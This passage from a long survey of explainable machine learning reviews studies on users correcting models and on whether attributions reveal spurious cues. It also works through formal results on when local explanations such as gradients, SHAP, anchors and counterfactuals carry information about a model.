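FIND's designers asked about the whole model partly because Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, suspected that people who fix one thing at a time may make the whole worse. Wu and colleagues asked 25 people with machine-learning training to improve a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The participants saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether to keep each one. For each word, they saw ten short excerpts from reviews and the model's F1 with and without the word, measured on 100 reviews. The model was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that retrained after every removal.

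On those 100 reviews, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 reviews that the participants had no information about, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The fall was small enough to be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that such edits do harm on average. But the improvement people saw on their screens didn't carry over to the other reviews, because they had fitted the model to those 100.

In a companion experiment, 100 crowdworkers made the same kind of decision with invented scores. How positive or negative a word sounded influenced them about three times as much as the score did, and the trained participants behaved similarly. Some of the trained participants ended up with better models, but Wu and colleagues found no pattern in their choices that explained the improvement.

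To see when editing helps, the researchers ran 97,200 simulations with three types of classifier and three datasets. Editing slightly improved models trained on 500 examples and tended to worsen those trained on 5,000. That fits the success of EluciDebug, whose users started with ten labelled messages. A person's knowledge of hockey helps a lot when a model has only five messages about it to learn from, but thousands of messages may already provide better evidence about a word than the person has. None of the simulated models was a neural network, though, and the simulated users only added, removed or replaced words and phrases.

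### Did the explanation help with the correction?

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, tested explanations and feedback separately, which the EluciDebug experiment had not done. They ran two experiments with 180 crowdworkers each, using the hockey and baseball messages and a naive Bayes model. The experiments differed only in how good the model was. Everyone reviewed 20 predictions, and half the people saw the model's three most influential words highlighted in each message. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named three words that should count.

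The researchers applied the feedback to the model after the sessions:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages used for training | 16 | 200 |
| Accuracy before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Average accuracy after feedback on labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Average accuracy after feedback on words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Seeing explanations changed these results by less than 0.2 percentage points. People who had never seen the model's reasons could name useful hockey words just as well as people who had. This suggests that much of EluciDebug's benefit came from the word controls rather than from understanding the model. But Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants gave feedback only once and never saw its effect, so unlike EluciDebug's users, they could not learn from the model's response.

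Explanations did make people more frustrated with the weaker model and less trusting of it, because they exposed how poor its reasons were. The chance to give feedback had the opposite effect, so explanations without feedback were the worst combination. Explanations raised frustration by a similar amount whether or not people could respond, which does not quite support the researchers' expectation that people would be frustrated mainly by seeing faults they could not fix.

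With the stronger model, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect on frustration. Explanations made people feel that they understood the model better. Asking people for important words without showing them an explanation lowered trust, compared with neither asking nor explaining. In both experiments people wanted to be able to give feedback, and many expected too much of the model. Of those who had given the weaker model no feedback, 53% thought it would now be right about a message it had previously got wrong.

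The effect of feedback on trust also seems to depend on the task. According to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), people who corrected an object detector in more detail came to view it more negatively. Each correction had a single right answer, whereas the studies that found positive effects mostly let users adjust a system to their own preferences.

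### Rewriting the prompt

Alice can correct a language model without any of this machinery by writing, "File Bob's messages by topic, not by sender." The sentence becomes part of the text the model reads but doesn't change the weights, so the correction lasts only as long as the instruction remains in that text. The instruction is easy to write, but there is no bar to show her how much it counts, so she has to judge that from the model's next answers.

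*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested how well people can improve a language model's labels by revising its prompt. Twenty participants used a spreadsheet tool to make a language model rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. They wrote a prompt, looked at the labels, revised the prompt and repeated this at least four times. At the end they labelled tweets by hand, and the researchers compared the model's labels with theirs. By this measure, only nine of the 20 had improved the model's accuracy, and many finished with a worse prompt than they started with.

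The tool could also show the model's explanations of its labels. He and colleagues expected these to be of limited use, because reading a tweet and labelling it usually takes less effort than reading the tweet and then checking someone else's reasons. They recommend starting with a small set of hand-labelled tweets, so that people can check whether a revision has made things better or worse.

Spoken corrections did better in *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025). Twenty people taught a system a shared physical activity by demonstrating and narrating it. The system turned this into a program and explained what it had learned through its own narrated demonstration, which people could correct in the same way. Most had time for only one round of corrections. On average, the programs became 16.7% more complete, which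 was statistically significant, and 6.9% more correct, which could be due to chance. Ninety per cent of participants said correcting the system was easy. Everyone received the system's explanation, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

### Editing the model's reasoning

Since many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a user could also correct a single step. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built an interface that splits the solution of a maths problem into separate steps, each with its goal, assumptions and result. If the user objects to a step, the model keeps the earlier steps and uses the objection to rewrite that step and the ones after it. People found this format more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text, but these ratings don't measure whether they corrected more wrong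 answers.

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) display the model's reasoning as a tree of topics that users can edit. They report that 16 participants could quickly spot and interrupt mistakes and steer the model towards answers that suited them. The prototype is meant for decisions with uncertain trade-offs, which seldom have one right answer, so it is hard to measure whether an edit improved the result.

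Both interfaces edit text that the model has written. *VERS* (2026) edits the model's internal state instead, and is perhaps the closest thing to a draggable bar for a language model. One component describes the state in words, and another turns words back into a state. The researchers changed the description, calculated how this changed the reconstructed state, and added a small step in that direction to the model's real state. When they edited doubt into the description, the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt rose from 8.8% to 35.1%. With a random change of the same size, the share was 6.5%. The researchers made the edits themselves, on reasoning that had led to correct answers. Nobody has yet shown that an end user could fix a mistake this way.

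### Correcting agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs or writing messages to other agents. The record of its steps can run to thousands of lines, and several recent tools make it easier to read. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people who had used coding agents found errors faster and more accurately with a visual summary than with the raw record. They had to understand the errors but did not correct them.

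*DiLLS* (2026) has the same limitation. Its participants worked out why a group of agents had failed and suggested improvements, but the researchers had no time to let them try these out. The researchers also had no agreed right answers to compare the diagnoses with. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), researchers gave eight people a list of the agents' errors, and the participants edited the agents' messages and settings to steer them towards the right output. The researchers observed the participants' strategies but had no comparison group.

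Hardly any of this evidence concerns end users like Alice. In the small study of *AgentStepper* (2026), a debugger for agents that write software, participants with little or no experience of such agents tended to understand the agent's behaviour less well. No controlled study seems to have tested whether explanations help lay people make better corrections to an agent.

The nearest controlled comparison is about repairing ordinary code. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers tried to fix faulty Python programs using either the standard error messages or versions that a language model had rewritten to be clearer. They found the rewritten messages more readable and less tiring, but did not fix significantly more programs with them and needed about as much time and as many attempts.

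## Do explanations help people notice a fault in a model?

Alice doesn't know in advance what is wrong with her model, whereas Ross and colleagues had planted their grey squares themselves. She will turn down the weight of Bob's name only if she notices that it counts for too much. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes more generally that people have to know about a spurious cue before they can do anything about it. An explanation might help them notice such a cue, since it can show a bad reason even when the prediction is right.

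### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that explanations help comes from Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments with LIME. In one, crowdworkers compared two classifiers of texts about Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original newsgroup posts, including their misleading headers and names, and the other on posts from which the researchers had removed many of these words by hand. On newsgroup posts, the original classifier seemed better, with an accuracy of 94.0% against 88.6%. On web pages about the same subjects, it was worse, at 57.3% against 69.0%.

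The workers saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with at most six words in each explanation, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, even though the other classifier was more accurate on newsgroup posts. They did best when a program selected posts that together covered as many influential words as possible. But they could compare two classifiers, whereas a person with only one model has to recognise a bad explanation without seeing a better one.

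The crowdworkers who deleted words from the original classifier's training data had no second model to compare it with. Ten people each marked words for removal, which produced ten new classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of those, and five more on each of the resulting 50. A round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. People largely agreed about what to remove, and 174 of about 200 words were each marked by at least half of them. However, their instructions already implied that some words did not belong, so they did not have to discover that the classifier had a problem.

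In the most famous experiment, researchers used 20 photos to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photos so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photos with LIME explanations.

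| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions were favourable. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The planted cue was easy to see and name, and nearly half the students had thought of it without any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photos a second time without explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reused the husky task to test whether people could predict a model's behaviour, included a group with uninformative explanations, in case any explanation at all made people pay more attention.

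The newsgroup headers are better evidence in one respect, because nobody planted them. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people in an earlier study looked at many mistakes on the same data without noticing the problem, and that many researchers unwittingly published classifiers that relied on words in these headers.

### Faults that an attribution can and cannot show

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights, or the inputs the model receives later. They then built image classifiers with four different bugs and compared the pictures that feature attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, produced for them.

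| Bug | How the researchers produced it | What the attributions looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue | Put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo | They highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | They looked much the same as with correct labels |
| Damaged weights | Replaced the weights with random ones, starting from the top layer | With several methods, they hardly changed |
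| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to models for digits, animals or everyday objects | Some looked like those from a model for clothing |

The attributions exposed the spurious cue but were unreliable for detecting the other bugs. The damaged weights are the most worrying case, because an attribution that stays the same after someone scrambles a network's upper layers can't help people notice that those layers are broken.

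The researchers also asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and an attribution for each prediction. They rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When a bug led to wrong predictions, the testers rejected the model and mostly gave the predictions as their reason, since they could see the mistakes without the attributions.

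In the test of the spurious cue, each breed appeared in front of the same background as in training, so the predictions were little help in spotting the fault. The ratings depended on the attribution method. With two methods that use the input gradient, the faulty model had a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for a sound model. With a third method, integrated gradients, both models had a median of 3, and the faulty one had a slightly higher average (3.05 against 2.81).

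Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the model's predictions. That is true for the other bugs, but it understates how much the attributions mattered for this one. Most testers said the highlighted areas were not the ones they expected, and with two of the three methods they rated the model lower as a result. Some would have sold the model anyway. The researchers also point out that people may behave differently when they don't know the subject. Someone who cannot read an X-ray, for example, could not spot a wrong prediction the way these testers could spot a wrong breed.

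### Checking a suspicion and discovering a fault

If Alice suspects that the model gives Bob's name too much weight, she can open one of his messages and see how the explanation scores the name. But suppose the model relies on the words "Sent from my phone" because her project group happens to travel a lot. She has no reason to suspect this. She would discover it only if she opened a message that ends with those words, the explanation included them, and she took them seriously as a reason.

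The wolf experiment met all of these conditions, since the students saw pictures with snow, LIME highlighted the snow, and everyone knows that snow is not part of a wolf. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when the conditions are not met. One model in the study estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. In the training images, a hospital tag appeared only on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and the model learned to use the tag. Other models learned to use a striped pattern or a blurred background.

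The attributions highlighted the tag in images that contained one, but in images without one they gave no reliable sign that the model would react to a tag. An engineer who inspected only X-rays without tags could therefore approve the faulty model. The blurred background was harder to detect, because the attributions failed to single it out even in images that had it.

The researchers found the same problem in two other kinds of explanation. One, TCAV, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as hospital tags, for which the user supplies example pictures. It revealed the model's use of tags, but only if someone thought to test for them. The other ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For an X-ray with a tag, many of the top-ranked images also had tags, but the user has to choose such an X-ray and notice what the images have in common.

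Adebayo and colleagues ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one group, but not the other, about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, again from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
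|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (an attribution) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group clearly rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people who used TCAV did so with one. The warning alone didn't help, since people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one. It was useful only with an explanation that directly showed whether the model had the fault people had been told to look for.

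Even without a warning, people rated the faulty model a point lower when they saw attributions or TCAV, which might be enough to make a careful person look again. The influential training images didn't help people tell the two models apart at all.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Its evidence comes from a new way of scoring the methods themselves. A method can score well because its output differs between sound and faulty models, but a person who sees only one model's output may still notice nothing.

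### Highlighted but harmless

Even someone who suspects a particular fault can be misled, because an attribution may highlight a cue that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues saw this in 2022 when they added tags to pictures of dogs. They scored each attribution on its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. The scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, for models that relied on the tag, and from 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not. Because the scores were so similar, anyone who suspected the tag would have found the suspicion confirmed in both cases.

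Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, studied this more closely with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained one group of models on pictures in which a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second group on pictures in which it was equally common on both, and a third on pictures without it. The first group had clearly learned to use the watermark, since these models did much worse when it was no longer more common on dogs.

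Yet all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for every kind of model, including those trained without it. The presence or absence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been correlated with one animal in training explained at most 3%. The attributions looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no model.

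This casts doubt on some earlier successes. In 2019, another group used one of these methods to argue that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues show that the highlighted watermark was weak evidence for that claim, though they don't show that the claim was wrong.

Other methods may do better. An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) adds a small white square to the corner of every training picture of a car. For the resulting model, the Grad-CAM method ranked that corner as most important in all pictures with the square and in 92% of those without it. A simple gradient map did so in 96% and 56%, respectively. Such maps could therefore alert a user to the fault even on a picture without the square, which is necessary for discovering it. The textbook still warns that such tools reveal a shortcut "only if you know to check".

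A more dependable check is to see how the cue changes the model's answers. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, takes training texts that do not belong to the class a cue suggests and compares how often the model wrongly predicts that class with and without the cue. If the error is more common in texts with the cue, the model probably relies on it. Alice could do the same by taking all the messages that do not belong in "project" and checking whether the program puts Bob's there more often than other people's. She could do this without an attribution, but only if she had already thought of Bob as a possible cue.

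### What data scientists missed

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and others used an additive model, which can show each feature's contribution as a graph.

The researchers built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might do with missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. They also split one type of employer into "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt."

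Participants answered a question about each of the six problem areas, so they knew where to look, and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding the problem. They still found only 2.5 on average. Four of the 11 noticed something odd about age, and one noticed the duplicate employers. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

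The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the features with the least effect on the model appeared to have the most. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had not ignored the content entirely. But they were no more likely to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use. Across the survey, about two thirds of people rated the model favourably. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in the explanation of a single prediction meant.

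Kaur and colleagues call this over-trust. Their studies show that a specialist can see a fault and explain it away. They cannot show whether the charts made participants less careful, because no participants worked without the tools.

People with less training are probably worse at noticing faults. In the survey, those with less experience of machine learning read the charts less accurately and were more willing to put the model to use. But end users like Alice have one advantage over the 11 data scientists, who hardly knew the income data. Alice knows her mail, so she might find a strange reason suspicious at once. She can use that knowledge only if she understands the explanation. EluciDebug's users understood a chart of words, but most overlooked the role of folder size.

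### Warnings and distractions

Two experiments from 2026 tested people who were not machine-learning specialists. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) recruited 42 people whose jobs involved decisions in fields such as marketing or operations. The participants worked with an additive model that predicted bicycle rentals and showed a graph for each feature. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it had picked up implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. They told participants that the model was imperfect, let them practise on 16 cases and showed them the right answers afterwards.

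Participants then predicted new cases with an average error of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly identified the range of a feature where the model was badly wrong 33% of the time; guessing would have given 17%. Being able to ask a chatbot about the graphs, rather than only read fixed answers, made no difference. Everyone saw the graphs, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or common sense about cycling. The result suggests that a warning, feedback and a readable model together help people find some faults, though participants missed most of them.

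In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) had 83 participants each judge eight law graduates with the help of a model that predicted whether they would pass the bar exam. The model used a crude rule that Black men fail and everyone else passes, and the researchers did not warn participants about it. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. Another also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw graphs of the candidate's scores and the results of similar candidates as well.

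All of this information was true, but none of it revealed which features the model used. The people who saw the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule. Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed it, so the experiment is not evidence against explanations that show a model's actual reasons. It shows that irrelevant detail can make people less likely to notice a fault that is visible in the predictions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly found that the better a language model's explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers.

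Designers can also display a suspected fault directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, the explanation showed how much bias each feature introduced and in which direction, so people no longer had to infer the bias from a list of influential features. But the designers had to decide in advance to look for bias.

### Letting a program suggest what to check

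If people are better at checking suspicions than at coming up with them, a program could supply the suspicions. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides pictures into meaningful parts and lists each part's average importance across many pictures. The list can reveal a shortcut that occurs in only a few pictures, which a person viewing them one at a time would probably miss. The method depends on the program treating the cue as a separate part. When Adebayo and colleagues tried a related method in 2022, it isolated the hospital tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for blur.

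*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses a language model to search for biases in a classifier. The language model lists several hypotheses, such as that a dog detector scores white dogs higher than other dogs, runs experiments to test them, and revises the list until it can describe the bias in a sentence.

People can also look for faults themselves if they have a way to test their ideas. In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025), four experts in AI, media ethics and related fields used an interactive tool to look for biases they had not known about in image generators. They found several, and the researchers' later analysis confirmed some of them. Unlike someone sorting mail, they were experts who had set out to find biases.

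Someone who sees a list of cues must still judge which ones are faults. Adebayo and colleagues note that judging whether a cue is spurious takes knowledge of the subject. Only Alice has that knowledge about her mail.

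## When does an explanation say nothing about the model?

In the cat and dog experiment by Clark and colleagues, the attributions highlighted the watermark whether or not the model used it, so a person looking at one could not tell which kind of model had produced it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) turn this problem into a general test by asking which additional models a user can rule out when she sees an explanation as well as the prediction.

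The test has been applied to explanations of single predictions, for models that work on tables of numbers. By this test, unless the user knows that the model is simple in some way, gradients, SHAP scores, most anchors and most counterfactuals don't meaningfully narrow down how the model might behave.

### The models that remain possible

The user starts with some background knowledge, for example that the model is a decision tree. This leaves her with a class of possible models, F. She sees the output for one input, x₀, and discards every model that would have given a different output. Then she sees the explanation, E(f, x₀), and discards every model that would have received a different explanation. If *f* is the real model, the two sets that remain are:

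F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)

An explanation is *trivial* if she discards no models in the second step, so that F_explain = F_predict. It is *non-trivial* if she discards at least one.

Discarding one model achieves little if an almost identical one remains. Günther and colleagues therefore compare how the remaining models behave on a random sample of other inputs, S = (x₁, …, xₙ). Each model produces a list of *n* outputs on this sample. F_predict|S is the set of all lists that the models in F_predict can produce, and F_explain|S is the same for F_explain. The explanation is *informative* for samples of size *n* if

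Pr(F_explain|S is strictly smaller than F_predict|S) > 0

To be informative, an explanation must have some chance of ruling out a list of outputs, on randomly drawn inputs, that was still possible after the prediction. Otherwise, it is uninformative, and any outputs that were possible on those inputs before the explanation are still possible after it.

This definition is easy to satisfy. An explanation meets it even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around x₀, because a random input can fall there. The definition also doesn't specify what the information is or how a person could extract it. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

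### Faithful but empty

Suppose a bank explains every loan decision by naming the largest number on the application form. An applicant who is 40 and earns €30,000 gets the explanation "30,000" whatever model the bank uses, so the explanation is trivial. Alice's explanation, "Filed here because the algorithm found it the best match", is trivial for the same reason.

An explanation can also depend on the model and still be trivial. If the explanation for filing a note under "project" is that the model's output was "project", it is faithful, but it would be equally faithful to any other model that made the same prediction.

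Günther and colleagues conclude that informativeness requires more than faithfulness, because an informative explanation must both reflect the model and add something to the prediction. This is true if faithfulness only means that the explanation depends on the model, but not if a faithful explanation must also be correct. By their definition, a program that displayed every slope with the wrong sign would be as informative as one that displayed the right sign, since a user who knew about the error could reverse it. A user who took the display at face value would get the sign of every slope wrong.

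A gradient explanation of a decision tree can be non-trivial but uninformative. A tree compares features with thresholds, such as whether income is at least €30,000, and gives the same output to everyone who ends up in the same branch. The gradient explanation reports the slope of the output at x₀, which is therefore nearly always zero. For an applicant who earns exactly €30,000, a slope of zero excludes trees with a threshold at that income, because they have no slope there. But for each excluded tree, there is another with a slightly lower threshold that the explanation doesn't exclude. The two trees differ only for people whose income falls between the two thresholds, and the thresholds can always be close enough that nobody in a given sample does.

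### A slope of 2

How much a user learns from a slope depends on what she already knows. Suppose a model f has a single input, and she learns that f(3) = 1 and that the slope at 3 is 2. She wants to know f(5).

If she knows that *f* is linear, she can use the slope to calculate f(5) = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Before the explanation, f(5) could have been anything, because any straight line through the point was possible.

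If she knows only that *f* is differentiable, f(5) can still be anything. To see why, start with a function that always equals 1, and add a tiny wave:

g(x) = 1 + (1/1000) × sin(2000 × (x − 3))

At 3 the wave is zero, so g(3) = 1. The slope of g there is (1/1000) × 2000 × cos(0) = 2. The function matches everything the user has learned, yet it never differs from 1 by more than 0.001. Multiplying the wave by a smooth factor can reduce it to zero before it reaches 5, so that g(5) is exactly 1.

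The same trick works on any other differentiable function that equals 1 at 3, whatever its value at 5. It also works if the user checks more than one input, because the wave can be made narrow enough to miss any finite sample. This is the core of Günther and colleagues' proof that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions.

A limit on the slope itself does not make the explanation informative. If the slope always lies between −4 and 4, the user can work out without the explanation that f(5) lies between −7 and 9. Learning that the slope at 3 is 2 doesn't narrow this range, because the slope can change immediately afterwards.

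She needs a limit on how fast the slope can change. If it changes by at most 0.5 per unit, then at 5 it is between 1 and 3. Its average between 3 and 5 is at least 1.5 and at most 2.5, so the function rises by 3 to 5 and f(5) lies between 4 and 6. If β is the maximum rate of change of the slope, the general rule is:

|f(y) − f(x) − slope at x × (y − x)| ≤ (β/2) × (y − x)²

With β = 0.5 and a distance of 2, the margin of error is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The margin grows with the square of the distance. At 13, which is ten units away from 3, the estimate is 21 with a margin of 25, so the user can't be sure that the output is higher there than at 3.

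### Which restrictions restore the information

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation. They assume that the features are continuous and that data can occur anywhere in the space.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope, or any polynomial | The slope has a limit and can change only at a limited rate, or the polynomial has limits on its degree and coefficients |
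| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each feature | The tree has a maximum depth |
| Anchor | A tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | The tree has a maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth or any continuous function, when a closer counterfactual may exist | The tree has a maximum depth, or no closer counterfactual exists |

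A counterfactual that may not be the closest one is also informative if the model's score can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, and the explanation includes the score for the changed input.

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP uses the model's outputs far from the input it explains. Suppose an applicant is aged 40.3 and has an income of €30,152.17. In the common version of SHAP that Günther and colleagues study, this applicant's scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs with exactly that age or exactly that income. If age and income are continuous, a random sample will contain nobody who matches on either.

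A deep tree can put each person in the sample into a tiny box of their own and give that box any output. If the tree leaves the outputs for the matching inputs as they were, and shifts the output in some other region to keep the average the same, the SHAP scores do not change.

A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it can divide the inputs into at most 2ᴷ boxes. Fitting some samples takes all of these boxes, with none left to correct the tree's average output. A tree that fits such a sample may therefore have the wrong average, and then its SHAP scores can't match those in the explanation.

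SHAP is uninformative even for additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. Each SHAP score correctly gives the feature's contribution minus its average contribution, but only for one value of the feature. If being 40 raises the output by ten points compared with the average, being 41 might lower it by ten. The graphs that Kruschel and colleagues showed of their bicycle rental model avoid this problem because they plot each feature's contribution across its whole range.

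SHAP can also be uninformative when features always move together. If a table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, SHAP still calculates what the model would do with 30 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit, a combination that never occurs. Günther and colleagues construct a case with two identical features where SHAP is uninformative even for very simple functions, because the scores can come entirely from the model's outputs for impossible inputs.

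A counterfactual gives the user more information if the program guarantees that it is the closest one. Suppose Alice learns that Bob's note would have gone to "sports" had it come from Carol. She then knows the output for that one altered note. If the program also guarantees that no smaller change would have had this effect, she knows that all closer versions still go to "project". Practical programs search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

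Collecting more explanations doesn't help either. The negative results hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap), because a complex enough model can satisfy each one by its behaviour in a small part of the input space.

### What the user would have to know

The class F describes what the recipient of the explanation knows, so a shallow tree does not help her if nobody has told her it is shallow. An end user usually knows nothing about a model's depth or smoothness, so the negative results apply to her even when the model is simple.

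Users will probably draw conclusions from an explanation even when it gives no information about the model. A doctor may read SHAP scores as a guide to how treatment would change a patient's risk, and a rejected applicant may act on a counterfactual, believing it still holds if another detail of the application changes. Both are making assumptions about the model's outputs on other inputs. Günther and colleagues point out that these conclusions may be false, and that a clearer display can't supply information the explanation lacks.

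*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes two such mistakes. One is to conclude from a positive SHAP score that increasing the feature would increase the output, which doesn't generally follow. The other is to conclude from a score of zero that changing the feature would have no effect. The second mistake is possible even with a linear model. If a credit score rises steadily with income, an applicant with exactly the average income gets a SHAP score of zero for income, although earning more would raise their credit score.

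One remedy is to include the missing knowledge in the explanation. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if the explanation also states how much the gradient can vary in a given neighbourhood. In the numerical example, the program would report a slope of 2 and add that within two units of 3 the slope changes by at most 0.5 per unit. The user could then work out the range from 4 to 6 without knowing anything else about the model. The developer would first have to make sure the statement is true, and users would have to notice and understand it, which most of EluciDebug's users failed to do with folder size.

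### Certain and likely conclusions

Günther and colleagues count as information only what a user can rule out with certainty. People don't usually need certainty, and two of the four kinds of explanation support conclusions that are probable but not certain.

Anchors are the clearest case. If 95% of the inputs that satisfy a rule get the same output, a user who draws 100 of them at random can expect about 95 to get that output. But the theorem classifies this anchor as uninformative for deep trees, because any particular set of inputs could consist entirely of exceptions. The proof starts from a fixed sample and constructs a tree for which every input in it is an exception. In practice, the model exists before the user draws her inputs, so she is extremely unlikely to draw only exceptions.

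SHAP scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. If the model puts an applicant's risk of default at 41% and the scores add up to 40 percentage points, the average predicted risk is 1%. At most 2% of people can then have a predicted risk of 50% or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. One applicant's scores therefore give a lot of information about the model's outputs for most people, though they don't determine the output for any other particular person.

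A gradient gives no comparable guarantee. To learn from it, the user would need an opinion about which functions are likely. If she thinks a steady trend is much more common than a microscopic wave at the point she asked about, a slope of 2 should raise her estimate of f(5). This assumption is reasonable for some models and not for others. Günther and colleagues cite findings that gradients are often noisy for ordinary image classifiers but often easy to interpret for classifiers trained to withstand small changes to the input. They leave the study of conclusions that hold with high probability to future research.

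Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees an attribution and has to decide between two possibilities, such as whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases. They prove that with SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods, no way of deciding is reliably better than a coin toss across all the models that a reasonably large neural network can represent. This too is a worst-case result, but they also found that such methods can fail on average, both in a calculation with random polynomials and in tests on eight datasets of tables and images. A user therefore can't assume that an attribution makes the right answer more likely, though the tests don't rule out that it sometimes does.

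They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, much as *UNMASK* does with suspected cues.

The positive results need as much caution as the negative ones. Günther and colleagues' proof for trees relies on a sample that uses up every box the tree can make. A tree of depth 10 can make 1,024 boxes, and a tree of depth 30 can make more than a billion. An explanation of the deeper tree is informative by their definition, but it may carry far too little information to help anyone. They say the natural next step is to measure how much information an explanation carries.

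It is also unclear how far the theorems apply to Alice's mail. The proof for SHAP needs a sample in which no input shares a feature with the one explained, but many of her messages share a sender or a word with Bob's note. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their result to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, while a feature that records whether a word is present has only two. Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work.

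### Information that an observer can use

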